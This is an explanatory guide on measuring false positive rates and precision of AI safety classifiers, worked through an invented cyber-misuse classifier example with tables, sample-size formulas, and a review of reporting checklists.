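An operator can calculate precision only if someone has measured both error rates on suitable cases. For example, a developer might need these rates for a cyber-misuse classifier, which reads each request to a coding assistant and flags those that seek help with attacking computers. The figures in this example are invented, but the same steps work for refusal tests, lie detectors and judges.

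### Define both classes in writing

The developer might define a harmful request as one that seeks practical help with entering, damaging or disrupting a computer system without its owner's permission. Defining harmless requests as "everything else" isn't enough, because it doesn't tell anyone which requests to collect. A better definition names a population, such as all other requests that users sent to the assistant in English during October. It also settles likely disputes in advance:

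| Request | Class | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Explain how a famous computer worm spread | Harmless | It describes an attack but gives no practical help |
| Find the security flaw in code the user wrote | Harmless | The owner has agreed |
| Write working password-stealing software for a novel | Harmful | The software would work whatever the reason |
| Scan a company's network for weak points | Unclear | It depends on whether the company agreed |

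*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks and found that 78% defined what they measured, but nearly half of those definitions were contested. For contested concepts, it suggests also stating what the concept excludes, for example that repeating a memorised answer is not reasoning. A misuse evaluation could likewise state that explaining an attack is not misuse.

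Unclear requests should have their own group, because the test becomes easier if the developer drops them without saying so. Suppose the developer collects 560 difficult requests that look harmless and sets 60 aside as unclear. The classifier flags 40 of the remaining 500, or 8%, but it also flags 45 of the 60. If all 60 were harmless, the false positive rate would be 85 out of 560, or 15%. The developer should therefore publish the number of unclear requests and how many of them the classifier flagged.

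### Collect harmless requests from three sources

The developer needs ordinary requests to estimate how often the classifier will interrupt real users. A random sample from the assistant's logs, with one request per user, best represents these requests. But such a sample contains few questions about security, so the developer also collects hard cases, such as homework on computer viruses and reports from system administrators. Finally, the developer adds matched pairs, in which a harmful and a harmless request differ as little as possible apart from the harm.

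| Group | Requests | Flagged | Share flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless, ordinary use | 3,000 | 3 | 0.1% |
| Harmless, hard cases | 500 | 40 | 8% |
| Harmless, matched pairs | 300 | 60 | 20% |
| Harmful, matched pairs | 300 | 240 | 80% |
| Harmful, from red-teaming | 300 | 285 | 95% |

These groups need separate results. Together, the three harmless groups have a false positive rate of 103 out of 3,800, or 2.7%, which isn't close to the rate for any of them. With 500 ordinary requests instead of 3,000, the same classifier would have a combined rate of about 7.7%.

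### Write matched pairs

In one pair, the user might ask how to get into a router. In the harmless version, the user has forgotten their own router's password. In the harmful version, the router belongs to a neighbour who refuses to share the password. Both requests mention routers, passwords and getting in, so those words don't distinguish the harmful request from the harmless one.

The two error rates don't show how often the classifier tells the members of a pair apart. For that, the developer counts the pairs by outcome:

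| | Harmless version passed | Harmless version flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful version flagged | 185 | 55 |
| Harmful version passed | 55 | 5 |

The classifier gets both answers right in 185 of the 300 pairs, or 62%. A rule that responds only to the shared topic would give both versions of a pair the same answer, so it would get no pairs right. Random guessing would get at most 25% right on average.

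Pairs can still contain accidental clues. If 170 of the harmless versions include the words "my own" and none of the harmful versions do, a rule that flags every request without those words gets 170 pairs right, nearly as many as the classifier. Writers can reduce this problem by starting half of the pairs from a harmless request and half from a harmful one, and by varying how they express permission. Phrases that mention a protective purpose can also make a pair much too easy, and *The Safety Operator* leaves them out of its pairs.

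Matched pairs work only if the difference is visible in the text. Two people might send the same request to scan a network, one with permission and one without, and no classifier could tell which was which from the words alone. Results on matched pairs are also a poor guide to the number of false alarms in real use, because few users send requests so close to the boundary between harmful and harmless.

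### Check the labels on both sides

Requests from real users can be harmful even if they look ordinary. At a prevalence of 0.1%, a random sample of 3,000 contains about three harmful requests. If nobody removed them and the classifier flagged all three, its false positive rate would appear to be 0.1% even if it had made no mistakes.

Developers often look for label errors by rereading only the cases that the classifier seems to have got wrong. Suppose a developer rereads the 60 flagged requests in the harmless half of the pairs and decides that 12 are really harmful. The false positive rate falls from 20% to 48 out of 288, or 17%. But some of the 240 unflagged requests may also be harmful, and those would count as misses. Checking only the apparent errors can therefore only improve the classifier's score. A fairer check is to reread a mix of apparent errors and apparent successes without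 seeing the classifier's answers.

Several people should label each difficult request independently. A study by Google Research and the Rochester Institute of Technology, reported by The Decoder, found that reliable benchmarks need at least ten raters per example, rather than the usual three to five. For the cyber test's 4,400 labelled requests, that would mean at least 44,000 judgements by people who understand computer security. The study also found that measuring the majority vote requires many examples with fewer raters each, while measuring the full range of opinion requires more raters on fewer examples. A reasonable compromise is to give every request two raters and send disagreements to a larger group.

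The developer should report agreement between raters separately for harmful and harmless requests. If two raters, without reading any requests, each mark a random 1% as harmful, they will still agree on 98% of them.

If a language model does the labelling, people need to check its work. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) recommends comparing automated judges with people on a representative sample. As with the judges of programming feedback, the developer also needs extra examples of the rarer class, which here is harmful requests.

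### Look for shortcuts

Harmful and harmless requests usually come from different sources, and the source affects how a request is written. Red-teamers may write long role-plays, while ordinary users write a line or two. Where possible, the developer should match the classes in length, language, format and source, and record where each request came from. Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues, in *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?*, review research showing that it is often hard to trace how, when and by whom a benchmark's data was made. Without those records, later users can't check whether a request's label can be guessed from its source.

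The developer then compares the classifier with rules that know nothing about cyberattacks:

| Rule | Accuracy | F1 | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier | 96% | 0.86 | 0.92 |
| Flag nothing | 86% | 0 | 0.50 |
| Flag everything | 14% | 0.24 | 0.50 |
| Classifier's answers with shuffled labels | 76% | 0.14 | 0.50 |
| Flag requests of more than 60 words | 87% | 0.60 | 0.80 |

The developer shuffles the labels by randomly reassigning "harmful" and "harmless" to the requests, keeping the number of each the same, and then scores the classifier's original answers against the new labels. Repeating this 1,000 times shows what scores the classifier could get by luck.

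Shuffling the labels can also expose mistakes in how the developer chose the classifier. Suppose the developer trained 50 versions and kept the one with the best test score. Repeating both the training and the selection with shuffled labels would usually still produce a score above 0.50. The excess over 0.50 shows roughly how much choosing a version by its test score might have inflated the original result.

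The length rule is the most worrying in this example. It flags 420 of the 600 harmful requests and only 380 of the 3,800 harmless ones, because most of the red-team requests are long. The classifier does better, but much of its score could come from length. In the matched pairs, where both versions are about equally long, the rule flags 150 requests of each kind, which is no better than chance. The classifier gets 62% of the pairs right, so it must also use something other than length.

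A score counts as evidence only if it beats all of these rules by more than the margin of error. This standard is sensible because Llorente-Saguer's punctuation rule and Chen's mark-counting rules did well. But beating simple rules doesn't prove that a classifier recognises misuse, because the classifier may rely on a clue that nobody tested.

Matching can also make a test underestimate the classifier's performance in use. Real attackers may write longer requests than other users, in which case length is a legitimate clue that matching removes. The developer should therefore match only the groups that test whether the classifier recognises misuse, and leave the ordinary sample as it is.

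### Decide how many harmless requests to test

The number of harmless requests depends on the false positive rate that the developer wants to rule out. If the true rate is *p*, the chance of no false alarms in *n* independent harmless requests is (1 − *p*)^*n*. Setting this chance to 5% gives the highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean result:

(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05, so *p* ≈ −ln(0.05) / *n* ≈ 3 / *n*.

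A clean result on 300 requests therefore shows with 95% confidence that the rate is below about 1%, and one on 3,000 shows it is below about 0.1%. These limits are one-sided. The upper end of a two-sided 95% interval is slightly higher, about 3.7/*n*, which is why 30 clean passes earlier gave a limit of 11.6% and not 10%.

Any false alarm raises the number needed:

| False alarms in the test | Negatives needed to show a rate below 1% | Negatives needed to show a rate below 0.1% |
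|---|---|---|
| 0 | 300 | 3,000 |
| 1 | 475 | 4,750 |
| 2 | 630 | 6,300 |
| 3 | 775 | 7,750 |

The cyber-misuse classifier raised three false alarms on 3,000 ordinary requests, so its estimated false-alarm rate is 0.1%. But the test shows only that the true rate is below about 0.26%.

A sample of 3,000 is therefore a minimum, and even a good classifier can fail the test. If the true rate is 0.01%, a tenth of the limit, the chance of no false alarms is 74%. If the true rate is 0.05%, half the limit, the chance is only 22%. To have an 80% chance of showing that a classifier with a true rate of 0.05% is below the limit, the developer needs about 19,500 harmless requests and can accept up to 12 false alarms. The developer should do this calculation, called a power analysis, before collecting any data.

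### Count independent requests

The formula also assumes that the requests are independent. If a developer generates 3,000 requests from 100 templates, a classifier that mishandles one template may flag all 30 of its requests. A standard correction is

effective number = *n* / (1 + (*m* − 1) × *ρ*),

where *m* is the number of requests per template and *ρ* is the correlation between the classifier's answers to requests from the same template. With *m* = 30 and *ρ* = 0.2, the 3,000 requests are worth only about 440 independent ones, and a clean result shows a rate below about 0.7%, not 0.1%.

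Running the same requests repeatedly doesn't solve this problem. Repetition helps when a classifier's answers vary from run to run, as a language model's often do. But running 300 requests ten times only improves the estimate for those 300 requests, and isn't equivalent to testing 3,000 different ones. In its statistical guidance, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology makes a related distinction between accuracy on a fixed test and accuracy on similar questions outside it. An operator cares about future requests, so the margin of error has to reflect the limited number of different requests in the test.

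### Set the threshold on other data

The developer also needs separate data for choosing the threshold. If the developer used the same 3,000 requests to choose the threshold and to measure the false positive rate, they could raise the threshold until no false alarms remained and then report a rate of zero.

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science recommends dividing test items into three sets: two to five items to explore how the model behaves, 70–80% to tune the setup, and 20–30% for the final result. The network says these percentages are only a rule of thumb and that the number of items usually matters more. Following them strictly would require 10,000 to 15,000 ordinary requests in total to leave 3,000 for the final set. For the cyber test, a sensible start would be 3,000 ordinary requests for setting the threshold and another 3,000 for the final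 test, since a limit of 0.1% is equally hard to estimate in both sets. Both versions of a matched pair must go into the same set. Otherwise the developer could tune the classifier on one version and test it on a near copy.

### Equal classes or the natural mix?

A developer with a fixed labelling budget has to decide how many harmful and harmless requests to include. Suppose the budget covers 2,000 requests, 1% of real requests are harmful, and a classifier catches 90% of harmful requests and flags 1% of harmless ones. The table shows typical 95% intervals for two designs.

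| | Equal classes | Natural mix |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful and harmless requests | 1,000 and 1,000 | 20 and 1,980 |
| Recall | 88% to 92% | 68% to 99% |
| False positive rate | 0.5% to 1.8% | 0.6% to 1.6% |
| Precision at 1% prevalence | 33% to 65% | 31% to 64% |

A test set with equal classes gives a far better estimate of recall than one with the natural mix, and only a slightly worse estimate of the false positive rate. When its results are reweighted to a prevalence of 1%, its margin of error for precision is about the same, so the natural mix has no clear statistical advantage.

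A random sample of real requests contains the kinds of requests users actually send. But if 1% of requests are harmful, a developer would have to label about 100,000 to find 1,000 harmful ones. Most developers will instead get their harmful requests from red-teaming. Those may be easier or harder to recognise than real attacks, and reweighting can't correct for that difference.

A test set with equal classes suits a developer comparing classifiers or studying their mistakes, because it provides enough cases of both kinds for every comparison. The natural mix suits an operator deciding whether to switch a classifier on or how many people to hire to review its alarms. An operator who only wants the precision can run the classifier on real requests and label just those it flags.

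The cyber test follows neither design exactly. The limit on false alarms determines the number of ordinary requests, and the 600 harmful requests are enough to estimate overall recall to within about three percentage points. The three harmless groups make up 86% of the test, so accuracy would be a poor summary, but the results for each group don't depend on that share.

### What to publish

A short table can hold everything a reader needs to judge the result. For the cyber-misuse classifier, it might look like this, with 95% intervals in brackets:

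| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Definitions | Written policy for both classes; English requests from October |
| Class counts | 600 harmful, 3,800 harmless, 60 unclear |
| Recall | Red-team requests 95% (92–97%); matched pairs 80% (75–84%) |
| False positive rate | Ordinary use 0.1% (0.02–0.3%); hard cases 8% (6–11%); matched pairs 20% (16–25%) |
| Pairs with both answers right | 62% (56–67%) |
| Unclear requests | 45 of 60 flagged |
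| Labels | Two security specialists per request; a panel settled disagreements |
| Threshold source | 3,000 other ordinary requests, before the final test |
| Baselines | Balanced accuracy 0.92; constant answers 0.50; length rule 0.80 |
| Precision at 1% prevalence | 90% (75–98%) |
| Precision at 0.1% prevalence | 47% (23–81%) |
| Precision at 0.01% prevalence | 8% (3–30%) |

The precision figures use the false positive rate for ordinary requests and the average recall of 87.5% across the two harmful groups. Their intervals account only for uncertainty in the false positive rate. The ordinary sample already contains the natural share of security questions, so adding the rates for hard cases and pairs would count difficult requests twice.

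The wide intervals are useful to an operator deciding how many reviewers to hire. At a prevalence of 0.1%, between about a quarter and four-fifths of the alarms could be correct, so the operator might reasonably want a larger sample first.

A single summary score would hide most of this. Bean and colleagues used GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, to help reduce 2,189 candidate articles to 522 for their own review. They checked the model against human labels on 50 articles and report an F1 of 84%. That score is compatible with any recall from 72% to 100%, so readers can't tell from it whether the model discarded almost none of the relevant articles or more than a quarter of them. Bean and colleagues acknowledge that the screening may have caused undetected errors of this kind, but they didn't publish the four counts, which would have taken one more line.

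Researchers who test only harmful requests can use the same template. They would enter "not measured" for the false positive rate and precision, and 100% for the constant baseline's recall.

### What existing guidelines say about negatives

The strictest of the established guidelines comes from medicine. STARD, the Standards for Reporting Diagnostic Accuracy Studies, is a list of 30 items that Patrick Bossuyt and colleagues last revised in 2015. Under STARD, researchers publish a table of test results against true diagnoses, with the same four outcomes as a safety test, and give 95% confidence intervals for their accuracy estimates. They also describe how they found their participants and what other conditions the people without the disease had. The equivalent of that last item in the cyber test would be stating how many of the harmless requests were homework, system administration or something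 unrelated to security.

Several other STARD items match steps in the cyber test. Under STARD, researchers report whether they chose the threshold in advance, whether the people who made the diagnoses knew the test results, how they handled unclear results, and how they decided on the sample size. STARD covers reporting, not design, so researchers can follow it and still use too few negatives or very easy ones, but readers will be able to tell.

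Medical research provides good evidence that the choice of negatives matters. In 1999, Jeroen Lijmer and colleagues compared designs of diagnostic studies using the diagnostic odds ratio, the odds of a positive test among people with the disease divided by the odds among people without it. Studies that compared known patients with a separate control group had ratios about three times as high as studies of ordinary clinical populations. The effect can be much larger in a safety test. The cyber-misuse classifier's ratio is about 19,000 for red-team requests against ordinary ones and 16 for the matched pairs.

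The safety-benchmark checklist that Yu and colleagues published in 2026 has 37 items, and none of them calls for harmless cases. The closest items concern confidence intervals, agreement between raters, the sources of prompts and the prevalence of each kind of harm. For prevalence, Yu and colleagues propose the formula

calibrated frequency = (1 − refusal rate) × prevalence.

For example, Claude 3 Haiku refused 97.8% of self-harm prompts in a benchmark called AIR 2024, and such prompts made up about 0.05% of a public collection of chatbot conversations. The formula gives about one answered self-harm request per 100,000 requests. This is a useful way to compare risks, but it covers only one kind of error. The matching formula for harmless requests is

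unnecessary refusals = false positive rate × (1 − prevalence).

If the model also refused 1% of harmless requests, it would refuse about 1,000 of them in every 100,000.

Yu and colleagues also use their checklist to audit AIR 2024, whose main score is the share of prompts that a model refuses. They find that it fully meets 7 of the 37 items, partly meets 15 and doesn't meet the other 15. Their criticisms include the lack of confidence intervals and the reliance on single exchanges. They don't mention that a model could get a perfect score by refusing everything, which is surprising because the checklist is thorough on many other problems.

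The Oxford-led checklist from Bean and colleagues doesn't call for negatives either. It covers language-model benchmarks in general, but several of its items would help a developer who already has negatives, such as sampling representatively, justifying the sample size and checking whether errors are related to something other than the property being tested. Many benchmarks could improve here, since only 16% of those in the review used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

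Government guidance has concentrated on what models can do. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* announced a draft guide in January 2026, with sections on choosing benchmarks, running them and reporting results. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) quotes the draft as focusing on "model capabilities", though many of its practices also apply to other behaviour. The Princeton researchers discuss practices such as measuring uncertainty, sharing results for individual test items and qualifying claims, but not adding harmless cases. The international network's guidance builds on the draft and explicitly leaves out refusal tests and advice on building new evaluations.

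Guidance on capability tests needs such a rule less, because giving the same answer every time rarely scores well. Always picking the first of four options on a multiple-choice exam scores about 25%. For detection tasks, NIST has used suitable measures. Its evaluation plan that includes text classifiers lists AUROC and the true positive rate at a fixed false positive rate, both of which require negative examples.

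One more item would fill most of the gap in the AI checklists: "Report the results on cases where the right answer is 'no', or state that the test has none, and give the score for answering 'yes' every time." This would take little work, because a benchmark's creators can calculate the always-"yes" score from the labels alone and can often borrow an existing set of harmless prompts. The harder steps, such as writing matched pairs and labelling thousands of real requests, matter most for classifiers that will block users or determine which alarms people investigate.
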